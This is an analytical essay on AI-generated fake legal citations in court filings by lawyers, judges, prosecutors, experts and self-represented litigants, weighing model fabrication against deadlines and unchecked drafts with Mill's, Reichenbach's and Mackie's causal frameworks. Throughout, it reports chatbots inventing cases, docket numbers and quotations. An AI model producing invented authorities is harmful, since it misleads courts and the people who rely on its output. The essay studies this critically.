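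Quebec is a better comparison because it has a civil code for private law, most of its people speak French, and its lawyers can use CanLII. Droit-inc reports that Courtready had found 37 decisions there by November 2026, or 13% of the Canadian total, although Quebec has more than a fifth of the population. Quebec may have proportionally fewer cases, or Courtready, which a Toronto-based former litigator co-founded, may miss more of them there. The difference could also arise because Courtready lists mostly nonexistent decisions, while a wrong guess at an article of a code will often give the number of a real article, as in the Colombian study.

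Judges attributed the errors to naivety in British Columbia, poor planning in Alberta, bad faith in Brazil, and failures of both supervision and individual lawyers in England. They were mainly deciding who should answer for the error, not how much the software contributed. Lee, who has read hundreds of cases from outside the UK, is confident that there is "no single explanation". He mentions misunderstanding of the tools, poor supervision, pressure to produce something that looks authoritative and, at worst, deliberate deceit.

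### Judges

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court ruling appeared to contain fictitious citations. According to National Magazine, nobody has established whether AI was responsible.

The evidence from the United States is firmer. Two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued error-filled rulings in unrelated cases on the same day in 2025 after failing to verify AI output, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. Wingate's order temporarily blocked a state law restricting teaching about diversity in public schools. It cited a nonexistent appeals decision, misidentified the parties, quoted invented passages of the law and relied on statements from people who did not exist.

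The district court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, called the errors "clerical", and said that the draft should never have gone on the docket. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction and gave the case to another judge. The appeals judges accused the district court, or its "AI agent", of having "ignored and manipulated governing law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda".

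An unchecked AI draft explains the slanted reading of the law, the imaginary witnesses and the wrong parties. An agenda might explain the slanted reading, but it doesn't explain the other two errors very well, because the lawyers in the case were bound to notice them.

Dechert reports that an Oklahoma state judge who did his own research drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases, and that he told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT.

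Judges have no clients, bill no hours and argue for neither side, so the error can occur without commercial pressure or an advocate's wish for a helpful case. In Wingate's chambers, as in many law firms, a junior person used AI on a draft and the person responsible did not catch the mistakes. Heavy caseloads may also be a cause. Far too few cases involving judges are known to say how often they make such errors compared with lawyers.

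### Government lawyers and expert witnesses

Prosecutors and other government lawyers have no billing targets either, but they have managers and heavy workloads. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the High Court in the summer of 2026 over two AI-invented cases cited in extradition appeals. According to GSMinfo, The Guardian reported in November that an acting senior prosecutor had cited another fictitious case. The prosecutor may have filed it before the apology. If not, any new checks the apology led to did not catch it.

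In Michigan, a chief judge questioned a US Justice Department lawyer about a nonexistent appeals court case that the judge thought AI had probably generated. Some months earlier, a former Justice Department lawyer in North Carolina had submitted false quotations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) mentions both cases. Private billing can't have been the cause, because these were government lawyers. Neither account includes the lawyer's explanation, so the cause could have been haste, ignorance or misplaced trust.

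People who know a great deal about AI can also submit fabricated citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images), an expert witness who specialised in the dangers of AI and misinformation used generative AI to draft his report, which cited academic articles that did not exist. Judge Laura Provinzino remarked on the irony in January 2025. The citations were to academic work, not law, but he too had failed to open the sources he cited. His knowledge of AI did not prevent the mistake, so better training about hallucination would not necessarily have prevented it either.

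### People without lawyers

People without lawyers are the largest group in the figures for all three countries that have a breakdown. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, or 59%. In Lee's UK collection they account for 64%, lawyers for 18%, and mixed or unclear cases for the rest. In Canada, Droit-inc puts their share at 83%, up from 78% in March 2026.

These are shares of known cases, not error rates. Canada's higher share could mean that free checking helps lawyers more than it helps people who have never heard of CanLII, but it could equally reflect which courts and tribunals publish their decisions.

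Liu and colleagues cite American courts that have noted that people without lawyers lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. One bankruptcy court also recognised that these people stand to benefit most from AI, since it can make the courts more accessible to them. Pfefferkorn, quoted by Willison, finds it unsurprising that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools, and scandalous that the tools have failed so many of them.

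Better writing also makes fabricated citations harder to notice. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, said in August 2026 that documents from people without lawyers were better written than before but contained more fictitious references, which courts now have to check one by one.

Litigants without lawyers have no law firm supervising them or billing for their time, so neither law-firm management nor billing can be the cause of their fabricated citations. Like the lawyers, many of them used AI and did not verify the result, but often for a different reason. They may not know that it is possible to look up a case, whereas a lawyer knows where to look and has a duty to do it.

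National Magazine argues that courts should therefore turn to the AI companies, which profit from the tools and warn users only in small print that they can make mistakes. The argument is strongest for people without lawyers, who are unlikely to recognise an invented case by instinct. It is weaker for Jisuh Lee, who had a professional duty to check citations and a free database to check them in. The article also says that the rules and penalties aimed at users have not slowed the rise in Canadian cases. But AI use was probably growing too, so we can't tell from the rise whether there would have been more cases without the rules and penalties.

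People without lawyers can be far beyond the reach of the usual remedies, as in a 2023 English tax appeal that the High Court summarised in *Ayinde*. Mrs Harber, who was contesting a penalty, gave the tribunal nine fake decisions that a "friend in a solicitor's office" had supplied. When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had produced them, she said it was possible, but she could not see that it made any difference. She then asked how the tribunal knew that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that the authority had provided the full judgments, and that anyone could read them on free public websites, which Harber had not known existed.

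## What recurrence across unrelated firms can prove about the cause

Fabricated citations turn up at solo practices and global firms, in judges' chambers, and in countries where looking up a case is free. This spread is the main reason for blaming the language model. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The firms are unrelated, so they did not learn the mistake from one another.
2. They differ in size, country and diligence.
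3. They all fail in the same way.
4. When the same effect appears in unconnected places, it probably has a common cause.
5. What these firms have in common is the language model.

The firms are mostly unrelated. A few cases involve two firms that worked on one brief, and a few lawyers appear several times, but hundreds of cases remain without these. But unrelated firms share more than the use of a language model. American litigators go through similar training, face similar deadlines and sign papers under the same rules.

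The firms may not all be failing in the same way. Only 53% of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis were fabricated citations, and most of the others were misrepresented cases or false quotations. Legal Reader notes that bad citations used to come from rushed deadlines, sloppy edits and misunderstood precedents. Some of the errors listed today could have the same causes.

### Who blames the model

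Nobody seems to have set out all five premises for AI incidents, but some methods of recording incidents favour the same conclusion. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that the AI Incident Database invites "an implicit emphasis on technical issues as the cause of failure", because its creators designed it for people who want to avoid failures in their own products. The database uses public information to classify incidents by technical cause, a method mentioned in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Anyone who looks for a technical cause of a fabricated citation will find one, even if other things also went wrong at the firm.

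Among writers on legal citations, Liu and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They write that the rapid adoption of language models turned individual instances into "a systemic problem", though they also blame filers who don't check their citations.

Other researchers reject the idea of a single technical cause. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes harms to "a variety of human and technical factors and their interactions". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly reports an association when a harm and a type of failure occur in the same incident, without claiming that one caused the other.

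Pfefferkorn writes that lawyers made mistakes long before AI, and that AI tools "have merely provided a new way to make those errors". The law librarian who compared the databases for the UNC Law Library had the impression that the problem "does not discriminate", which is close to the second premise. But he saw only risks that everyone already knew about, not an unknown failure in either AI systems or lawyers.

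*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing the causes of one incident from looking for patterns across many. A detailed sanctions order like the one in *Mata* allows the first kind of analysis. The argument from recurrence is an attempt to identify the cause from the pattern alone.

### Mill's methods of agreement and difference

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described the method of agreement, a way to find a cause by comparing cases that share an effect but otherwise differ as much as possible. If the cases have only one earlier circumstance in common, that circumstance is probably the cause.

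The Butler Snow lawyers had excellent databases and a written AI policy, so comparing them with Schwartz rules out poor research access and the lack of a policy as necessary causes. But the two cases have at least two circumstances in common: a language model generated the citations, and nobody verified them before filing. The method of agreement can't be used to tell which of them contributed to the fabricated citations being filed.

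Mill saw that the method has a further weakness, which he called plurality of causes, meaning that the same effect may have different causes in different cases. Perhaps one firm filed fabricated citations because it had cut back on research and another because junior lawyers deferred to a partner, and the model was incidental in both. Mill's remedy was to collect more cases, as varied as possible. If one factor is present in hundreds of otherwise dissimilar cases, either that factor is a cause or there are about as many causes as cases, and the second is hard to believe. This is a good reason to take recurrence seriously, but only if the investigator did not choose the cases because they contained that factor.

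Even in a fair sample, a factor shared by every case may not be the cause. Mill wrote that the method of agreement can show only that such a factor is "either the cause, or another effect of the same cause". For example, overwork could lead a lawyer both to use a chatbot and to file bad citations, so the two would occur together even if the chatbot contributed nothing to the errors.

Mill preferred the method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one factor. If the effect occurs only in the case with that factor, the factor is the cause or an indispensable part of it. He thought one such pair could be enough to show this.

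Schwarcz and colleagues' experiment with law students comes close to this, because the researchers decided who used AI for which task. The general model, o1-preview, introduced some hallucinations into the students' work, but Vincent AI introduced practically none. So giving someone a language model can be enough to put false law into a draft, depending on the tool. The experiment could not show how much of that false law a signing lawyer would have removed.

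The brief in *Lacey* allows a rougher comparison between the citations the K&L Gates associate had verified and the ones from Copeland's outline, which contained the errors. Both sets were for the same client and deadline. But the unchecked citations were also the ones Copeland had prepared with AI tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of not checking.

Mill also recommended looking for a factor that rises and falls with the effect. Model quality alone does not track the number of recorded cases well. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's fabrication rate had fallen steeply by mid-2024, but Vaquill counts 14 US database entries involving lawyers from 2024 and 207 from 2025. Greater use of AI and better detection could easily have outweighed the improvement in the models.

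### Reichenbach's common-cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the fourth premise its best-known form in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó quotes him in *The Common Cause Principle*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common ...". If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, we look for a blown fuse rather than assume that both bulbs happened to fail together.

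The precise version concerns probabilities. Let $A$ and $B$ be two events, neither of which causes the other. They are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance:

$$p(A \cap B) > p(A)\,p(B).$$

Reichenbach held that there must then be an earlier event $C$ that makes both more likely and accounts for the correlation. Once we know whether $C$ happened, learning that $A$ occurred tells us nothing more about $B$:

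$$p(A \cap B \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C),$$

and the same equation holds when $C$ did not happen.

Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works it out with numbers. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% after bad food and 10% otherwise. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. The food was bad on about 88% of the nights when both are ill, so even a real common cause need not explain every coincidence. Language models could likewise have caused the general increase in fake citations without having caused a particular one.

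Reichenbach's principle would apply to two law firms if one were more likely to file a fabricated citation in months when the other did. Measuring that correlation requires data on the months in which they filed none. Charlotin's database lists only failures, so it can show that many firms made similar mistakes but not that their mistakes were correlated. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with fried fish. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura have a common origin in a Moorish dish, but their resemblance is not a probabilistic correlation, so the principle does not apply to it.

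If someone collected the missing data, they might find that fabrications at the two firms were correlated because neither firm had any before 2023 and both had some afterwards. That correlation would still be weak evidence of a common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, for example, have both risen for centuries without a common cause. Anything else that increased after 2023 would also correlate with the fabrications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also warns that a factor can satisfy all of Reichenbach's equations without being a common cause.

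A better test would use a change that affects some firms and not others. If a developer released a version of its model that fabricated more often, errors should rise at the unrelated firms using it, but not at firms using another company's model. If errors among users of the same version still tended to occur in the same weeks, something else, such as court deadlines, would have to be causing that. No such data seem to exist, and collecting them would be difficult because most court decisions don't identify the tool, let alone the version.

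### Why the AI in every entry proves nothing

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{p(H_1 \mid E)}{p(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{p(H_1)}{p(H_2)} \times \frac{p(E \mid H_1)}{p(E \mid H_2)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that language models cause most fake citations, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that careless firms would file about as many without language models. The evidence is that an entry involves AI.

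If a register covered all fake citations, whatever their origin, AI might be involved in 90% of its entries under $H_1$ and 30% under $H_2$ (these figures are invented). But Charlotin's list includes a decision only if it concerns AI-generated errors, so practically all its entries would involve AI under either hypothesis.

| Source of the entries | Probability of AI under $H_1$ | Probability of AI under $H_2$ | Likelihood ratio, one entry | Likelihood ratio, ten entries |
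|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of all fake citations | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 59,049 |
| Charlotin's database | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader who started with even odds on $H_1$ would become almost certain of it after drawing ten random entries from the complete register and finding that all ten involved AI. Reading all 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database would leave the odds even, because the database is limited to AI cases and each matter therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The few exceptions for unconfirmed AI use don't help, since nobody knows which of them actually involved AI.

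Mill warned against this mistake without using probability theory. He wrote that once we are sure of the facts, more cases "all of the same kind" add nothing to the evidence.

The inclusion rule doesn't determine facts such as the name of the tool or the exact form of the error, so these can still count as evidence, as long as we allow for differences in what people notice.

### Evidence that does separate the explanations

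Liu and colleagues note that invented cases were rare before language models. If carelessness alone were enough to produce them, we would expect careless lawyers to have been filing them for decades. This is roughly Mill's method of difference, applied to the same profession before and after 2022.

Even if nobody was looking for fakes then, lawyers still had to read their opponents' cases to answer them. Avianca's lawyers discovered that *Varghese* was missing without suspecting AI. Earlier opponents would have missed some invented cases, but probably not nearly all. The comparison is imperfect because other things also changed, including the number of people who sue without a lawyer.

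The form of an error also gives evidence about its cause. A hurried person who copies a reference may swap two digits or take the number from the line below. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, one of the filings that Liu and colleagues describe, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, a Pennsylvania decision of 27 March 2019, but gave the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York dated a day later. A language model could have produced this combination, but so could a person who copied the wrong number.

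The invented *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, with its docket number and judges' initials, is much harder to explain as a slip. A person would have had to make it up deliberately and would have had hardly any reason to lie, since few lawyers would dispute the rule it supported.

The type of error can raise or lower the odds that AI was used. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose nonexistent cases with full references make up 30% of the errors in unchecked AI drafts but only 1% of the errors people make unaided. Finding one then multiplies the odds of AI use by 30. If wrong page numbers make up 10% of AI errors and 50% of human ones, finding a wrong page number divides the odds by five. A database that counts both as AI errors therefore mixes strong evidence of AI use with evidence against it.

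The most direct evidence comes from laboratory tests. ChatGPT fabricated citations when Liu and colleagues gave it their drafting prompts, with no lawyer, client or deadline involved, so carelessness at a law firm can't explain those fakes. Without lawyers, though, the tests can't show how many fakes would have been caught before filing.

These three kinds of evidence make it very unlikely that firms would be filing so many invented cases without language models. The evidence that language models are behind false quotations and misread decisions is much weaker, because people also produce these unaided.

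### Diligence on paper and in practice

The second premise is that the error occurs at every level of diligence. This is true if diligence means having a policy, since Butler Snow, K&L Gates and Sullivan & Cromwell all had rules on AI and still filed fake citations.

Diligence could instead mean that someone opened each cited decision in a reliable source. Charlotin's database does not record whether this happened, but it cannot have happened for a wholly invented case, because there is no decision to open. A diligent lawyer who looked for the case would find nothing and remove the citation.

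A few cases come close to being exceptions. Schwartz did part of the check by looking for *Varghese* before citing it, but he ignored the result. Someone who only clicked one of the mistaken links in Westlaw or Lexis might think a fake case was genuine, but they would see the mistake if they read the name at the top. The manual check at Latham & Watkins missed a false title and authors, but the article itself was real.

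The failure to properly verify the invented cases is no better evidence against the firms than the presence of AI is against the model. All these lawyers had a duty to check, but their failure to do so does not explain why the number of fakes grew.

Exceptions are more likely to be found among misrepresented citations, because a person can read a real decision and still misunderstand it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. That suggests somebody doubted the quotations, but it doesn't show that anyone read the decisions, since a proper reading should have exposed the false statements too.

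An Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, involved a similar partial correction. According to Vaquill, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a coverup. The $110,204.38 penalty is the largest Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer.

To find out how well diligence works when someone actually does it, researchers could read the orders in the 933 matters that involve a real authority cited for the wrong point and look for any statement about who had opened the authority. If many of the people citing these authorities had read them carefully, verification would be a weaker safeguard than courts assume. Many orders probably don't include this information, and lawyers facing sanctions have an interest in claiming that they read the case.

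### What "the model" can mean

In the fifth premise, the firms share "the language model", which could mean one version of a product, all the models from one developer, or language models as a class.

A single model version can't have caused all the cases. Schwartz used ChatGPT in early 2023, and OpenAI has replaced its default model many times since. If the fault had been limited to that version, the fabricated citations should have stopped when people moved to newer ones.

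OpenAI's models are a more plausible candidate, because court decisions name ChatGPT more often than any other tool. Of the 117 US lawyer entries in which Vaquill found a named tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, 6 Copilot, 5 Gemini and 3 Perplexity, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers.

Different products can run on the same model, so these figures overstate the variety of models. Pfefferkorn, for example, counted Ghostwriter Legal as ChatGPT because it runs on ChatGPT. But Claude comes from Anthropic and Gemini from Google, so the models involved are not all OpenAI's.

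The true shares are unknown because another 466 entries list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT's share of all 587 entries could be from about 10% to 89%. Courts often don't need to identify the tool. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer named Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the Fifth Circuit did not determine which had produced the errors.

That uncertainty matters little for rejecting the idea that only one developer's models are at fault. Mill wrote that a single case that eliminates a possible cause is "of more value than the greatest multitude of instances" that don't. One well-documented fake from Claude, such as the invented quotations in *Brooks v. Lowes*, does more to rule out an OpenAI-only explanation than a thousand more ChatGPT cases could to support it.

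This leaves language models as a class. Mill discussed a similar problem with heat, which can come from friction, percussion or chemical action. None of these is always present when heat appears, so he advised looking for what they have in common. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all generate text by predicting tokens, and their developers have had similar reasons to reward guessing. A conventional keyword search, by contrast, can return an irrelevant case but does not write a new one. Schwartz couldn't find what he needed on Fastcase and had no case to cite until he asked ChatGPT.

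Language models as a class can be the cause without every product being equally risky. The students' results with Vincent AI suggest that a tool that contains a language model can still add few errors to a person's work if the model has real sources to draw on.

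## Deadlines, workload and habit as a rival explanation

Unrelated law firms share working conditions and habits as well as language models. Their lawyers work to court deadlines, handle many cases at once, hand drafts to junior staff and keep hearing that they should use AI. Some also cite decisions they haven't read. Any of these could be a common cause of fabricated citations, and all except the push to use AI are much older than ChatGPT.

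In the strongest version of this explanation, chatbots did write the fakes, but only because a lawyer without enough time will sign whatever text is available, whether it comes from a paralegal, an old brief or a chatbot. Without chatbots, the errors would look different, but the same lawyers would still file unchecked citations. Pfefferkorn comes close to this view when she points out that AI tools also seem to offer a way out of "time crunches and insufficient support", which gives the most overworked lawyers the most reason to use them.

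### What lawyers told the courts

Most of the evidence for this view comes from lawyers explaining themselves to judges. In September 2025, the technology news site 404 Media collected such explanations from court records in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The lawyers mentioned computer faults, illness, family emergencies and demands to take on more work, but most often blamed their assistants.

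An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief, so he gave it to a paralegal and did not review the draft carefully. A Florida lawyer with little experience of appeals, who was handling one for free, hired a contract paralegal to help draft the brief. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline, while they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits. At least seven of the lawyers had signed something that somebody else had drafted or researched, and at least three blamed haste or a deadline. Delegation therefore seems to matter at least as much as lack of time.

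The deadline was unusually tight in *Kaur v. Desso* (Nardacci, 2025). Dennis Desmarais represented a woman whom immigration officials had caught near the Canadian border and might soon deport to India. Judge Nardacci asked for an additional brief, and Desmarais filed it within five days. He told her he had lost three days of work to a respiratory infection. He drafted the brief with Claude and did not check it, although he knew that AI tools invent quotations. The brief attributed false quotations to four real Supreme Court decisions.

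Desmarais had considered asking for more time but thought the judge would disapprove, since his own client had asked for urgent treatment. Nardacci thought he should have asked for a short extension. The government pointed out false quotations on 20 June, and Desmarais had still done nothing about them when Nardacci questioned him on 24 June. Lack of time explains the unchecked draft better than it explains his failure to act during those four days.

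In a patent suit in Kansas, the plaintiff's lawyers had 24 days to answer the other side's motions. Sandeep Seth, whose practice consists of himself and a paralegal, researched and drafted much of the response with AI while his mother and aunt were in hospital. Both later died. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), nobody on the team asked for an extension or, apparently, discussed one. The lead lawyer never looked at the briefs, and the local counsel received them on the day they were due. Seth's family crisis may explain why he didn't check the citations, but not why none of the four colleagues whose names were also on the briefs did. The court found that all five had violated Rule 11. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports fines of $3,000 each for two of the colleagues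 and $1,000 for the local counsel.

Liu and colleagues cite both cases, along with a lawyer's response in the New Mexico case *Dehghani v. Castro*, as examples of lawyers giving lack of time as a reason for not checking.

### Why these explanations are weak evidence

A sympathetic explanation can lower the penalty. Nardacci fined Desmarais $1,000, although courts had generally fined lawyers in his position between $1,500 and $15,000. Her reasons included the emergency, his illness and his immediate confession. In *Hall v. the Academy Charter School* (2025), a lawyer who had not checked a clerk's draft said her husband's recent death had affected her concentration. The magistrate judge accepted this and imposed no fine, as Smith (2025) reports in *NY Judge Declines Monetary Sanctions Over Fake AI Citations*.

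Both explanations may well be true. But a lawyer who never checks citations has a reason to tell the judge about a bad week instead of the habit. Desmarais's admission that he knew about hallucinations is more believable than most of what lawyers say in these proceedings, because it hurt his case. Nardacci relied on it to find bad faith.

Other explanations are hard to believe. One New York lawyer blamed vertigo. He also said that he had found malware on his office computers and that the cases in the document he filed differed from those in the version he had prepared. In what appears to be the same case, a New York state court called the lawyer's 94-page response "an extremely odd document".

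Lawyers' accounts of being under pressure when they filed fabricated citations, even if true, do not show that pressure caused the error. If most litigators are busy in most weeks, most of those who get caught will have been busy, whether or not it contributed. Measuring the effect of pressure would require knowing how many lawyers who checked everything were equally rushed. Fortune (2025) called these cases outliers. If that is right, many lawyers with deadlines avoid filing fabricated citations.

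The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's database shows time pressure compounding the problem. But the entries have no field for deadlines or caseloads, so this claim probably comes from the same explanations given to judges. Scott Schlegel, a judge who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told AFP, the newspaper's source, that time pressure was no excuse for not reading the cases.

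### Unread citations before ChatGPT

Citing unread work is easier to document among scientists than among lawyers. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many scientists had consulted the papers they cited. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same slip independently, so most of the repeats must come from copying.

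Let $T$ be the total number of misprinted citations and $D$ the number of distinct misprints. On average, other authors repeated each misprint $(T-D)/D$ times, or about 3.4 times here. A correct citation should attract about as many copies as a misprinted one, because the people who copy it don't know the difference. For every citation that somebody took from the original paper, there should therefore be about 3.4 copies. The share taken from the original is then

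$$R \approx \frac{1}{1+(T-D)/D} = \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23 .$$

Allowing for new misprints that people make while copying lowers this to 0.22. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the method to twelve papers and got values from 11% to 58%. They concluded that scientists copy about 70% to 90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

Critics objected that someone can read a paper and still copy the reference from elsewhere. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because someone who used a wrong page number to look up the original would probably notice the mistake. The safer conclusion is that most authors copied the reference, whether or not they had read the paper.

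If lawyers reuse citations from old briefs in the same way, many of them were filing authorities they hadn't read long before 2023. That would support the pressure explanation for why lawyers don't verify citations. But a copied reference normally leads back to a real work, even if the page number is wrong. The misprint study doesn't measure how often scientists invented papers, because it covered only citations to papers that exist.

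Counting how often each fabricated legal citation appears would help show where the fakes come from. The same few would turn up in unrelated cases if lawyers were copying them from one another's briefs, whereas most should appear only once if language models generate them afresh, although similar prompts might produce some repeats. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

The best evidence on lawyers' errors before ChatGPT is a list of 17 slips that Liu and colleagues' software found in federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021. Seven are misspelled case names, such as *Fuentes v. Shervin* for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Five are wrong volume or page numbers, such as 624 F.3d for 642 F.3d. The other five are misquotations, most of them tiny, such as "vesting authority" for "vesting of authority". One replaces "so abstract and sweeping" with "so theoretical and broad", but the researchers planted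 misquotations in the briefs by swapping synonyms, so that one may be theirs.

The software also flagged as nonexistent three citations that the researchers could neither find nor rule out. These look like slips too. One refers to a 2010 decision in "F. Supp.", a series that "F. Supp. 2d" had replaced by then, so the lawyer probably left out the "2d".

The test set contained roughly 1,000 citations that the researchers had not altered. If people invented cases as often as the best GPT-4o release did, at 1.23%, about 12 would be fake, and at GPT-5.1's rate about 66 would be. The comparison favours the human authors, because these were finished appeal briefs and the models' drafts were unedited. The sample is also too small to rule out rare inventions. If one citation in 10,000 were made up, a sample this size would probably contain none.

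People occasionally invented citations before chatbots were available. One example is *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, from Puerto Rico in 2009, which Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote without explaining how the citation came about. But that is a single case, and Charlotin has been adding five a day to his list.

### Testing the predictions

If pressure by itself produces fabricated citations, the record should look different from what we would expect if they come from language models.

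| | If pressure alone is enough | If language models produce the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Invented cases were already common before 2023 | They became common once people drafted with chatbots |
| Type of error | Misspellings, swapped digits, copied mistakes, misread cases | Complete references to cases that don't exist, and invented sentences in quotation marks |
| People without a law firm's pressures | Few fabricated citations | Fabricated citations wherever people file unchecked AI drafts |
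| Time available | Few fakes in drafts written without time pressure | Fakes in drafts however much time there is |

The timing fits language models much better than deadlines, workload or habit. Invented cases were rare before 2023, although lawyers already had deadlines, heavy caseloads and junior staff. They were also already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, a rule that Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) calls long-standing. By Charlotin's figures, hallucinations in court filings rose eightfold in the year to mid-2026. Better detection may account for part of that rise, but lawyers' workloads can't have grown nearly as fast.

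A defender of the pressure explanation could point to a new pressure on lawyers to use AI, which could well have contributed to the rise. 404 Media writes that few people dispute that the legal industry is under great pressure to use AI. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers*, which promotes AI to small firms, claims that professional tools can save a lawyer up to 240 hours a year. But this pressure leads to invented cases only by getting lawyers to use language models, so it can't replace the model as an explanation.

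The claimed savings also make lack of time a less convincing excuse. At five minutes per citation, a lawyer could check 2,880 citations in 240 hours. But a firm that fills the saved hours with new cases will have none left for checking, and Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings.

Invented cases also point to language models. The brief in *Lexos* twice cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, with a docket number, a Westlaw number, a date and a quotation that supported the argument. No such case exists, and the docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal that the *Lexos* judge had herself decided. This citation, like the invented *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, is hard to explain as a tired lawyer's mistake. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* also says that fabricated citations are more likely to come from generative AI "than the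 human mind", though this is a judgment rather than a measured result.

Quotations are less clear-cut because people misquote too, but the size of the error helps to distinguish human mistakes from AI ones. The slips from 2012 to 2021 mostly changed a word or two of a real passage, whereas Desmarais's brief attributed an entire sentence to a Supreme Court decision that contains no similar wording. The brief in *Lexos* also has an error that a person could have made. It credited a well-known passage about cross-examination to a Tenth Circuit case, but the words come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert*. Pressure without AI remains a serious explanation for misplaced quotations like this one and for real cases cited for the wrong point.

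Litigants without lawyers also file fabricated citations, though they have no billing targets, caseloads or junior staff, so none of these is necessary for the error. But they do have court deadlines, and probably jobs and families too. Judges whose rulings contain AI errors have heavy workloads, so lack of time remains a possible cause in both groups.

The drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues rules out deadlines as the reason ChatGPT invents cases, since it did so without one. The court cases can't show whether lawyers with more time remove more of these fakes. Desmarais had only days, but the *Lexos* team had more than three weeks and Schwartz had an extra month. Researchers could test this by comparing briefs filed after an extension with similar briefs filed on the original date, including those without errors.

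Pressure therefore explains some of the skipped checks, probably including Desmarais's, but not why the drafts contained invented cases. A simpler explanation for some skipped checks is that the lawyer who signed assumed the drafter had already checked the draft, as happened in *Lexos* and in many of 404 Media's cases. An extra week would not necessarily have changed that assumption.

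## Fabrication and missing verification as joint causes

A fabricated citation reaches a judge only when a draft contains an invented case and the lawyer files it without checking. A check would give the lawyer the chance to delete the invented case before it did any damage in court, though skipping the check has no such consequence if all the cases are real.

### The but-for test

Courts commonly test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular event. *Lexos*, the patent suit in Kansas, is a useful example because its invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, got past five lawyers. Straight Arrow News reports that Sandeep Seth had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs.

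Fabrication and missing verification both pass the but-for test. Seth would have had no *Hockett* to cite if the case had not been invented, and the judge would never have seen the citation if someone had looked for the case and found nothing. Each lawyer's own failure to check also passes, since a check by any one of them would have kept the citation out. This assumes that lawyers leave out cases they can't find, which Schwartz did not do with *Varghese*.

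The test gives the wrong answer when the causes present are more than enough to produce the harm. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), mentions a man facing a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at the same moment. He would still have died if only one bullet had hit him, so neither passes the test.

The same problem arises in *Lexos*, where the brief that cited *Hockett* also credited a Supreme Court passage to a Tenth Circuit case. If the harm is that the judge received a brief with a false citation, neither deleting *Hockett* nor correcting the attribution would alone have prevented it, so by the but-for test neither error caused it. This matters because many of the briefs contained several fakes, and "even a single fake case can be sanctionable", as the Sixth Circuit wrote in *Whiting*.

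### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Mackie's definition of a cause starts from a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit, the flammable material nearby and the lack of a well-placed sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, and the other two conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, and it was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire.

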